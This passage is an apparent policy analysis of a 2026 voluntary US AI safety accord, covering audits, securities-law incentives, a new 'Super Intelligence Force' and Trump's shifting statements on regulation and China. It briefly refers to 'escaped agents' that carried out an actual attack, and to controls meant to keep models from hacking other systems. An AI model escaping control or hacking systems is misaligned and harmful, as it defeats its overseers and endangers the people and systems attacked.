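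According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and "alignment" (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) and to keep models from hacking other systems. The accord therefore covers loss of control, which the June benchmark does not measure, but it has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this group as an oversight board.

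Officials' best defense of the accord is that audits can create legal duties. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, told Curi that outside audits and reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors. If an auditor tells a board that its controls are failing and the company tells shareholders that they work, the shareholders can sue. This gives executives more reason to be honest about a problem than to fix it, because a company can disclose a risk accurately and still release the model. People harmed by the model may not be shareholders, in which case they could not bring such a suit.

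On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, Duball notes. Self-policing works only if executives act on what internal controls find. The accord leaves room for something stronger, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May order, called the accord a start.

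Trump was less interested in going further. The same day, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, because the United States was "leading by a lot", and that there would be no second place in the race with China. A 30-day review is less risky for a country that is leading by a lot than for one that is barely ahead.

Trump responded more strongly to Mythos than to the escaped agents, although the second incident involved an actual attack. In June he set deadlines for agencies and told them to build a classified test, while in September he mostly left the work to the companies. One likely reason is that Mythos looked like a weapon that enemies might use, a kind of threat that security agencies know how to handle. The September warnings also came with a demand to slow down, weeks before an election, and Trump took them as an attack on his economic record.

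### From the midterms to Shenzhen

On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Kupor is a co-chair. They have 120 days to recommend a policy, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027. Kupor told Curi that they might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, and argued that a fixed law would soon be obsolete. He also said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the main point, which was that "we need to win".

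On November 3 the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. Five days later, *60 Minutes* aired an interview in which Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails" (CBS News, *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working on them with Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress. His condition was that the rules must not put the United States in "a deep second position", and he claimed that China did not restrict its own developers.

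He was wrong about China, which requires developers to put their models through a government security review. If Trump's condition is only that American rules be no heavier than Chinese ones, it allows rules considerably heavier than the voluntary review he signed in June.

On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Subramanian, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News has "globalist regulation". The second version would fit his audience and his attack on a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations in September, and would leave him free to accept American rules. But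 in both versions he then rejected "anything to control and stifle SI", his new name for AI.

Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which could cost Nvidia far more in sales than a month's delay is likely to cost a model developer. The administration accepted that cost because it expected the rule to hold China back. Although the model that prompted the June order was American, the administration has not accepted a mandatory license for AI models, which Trump expects would hold back American companies.
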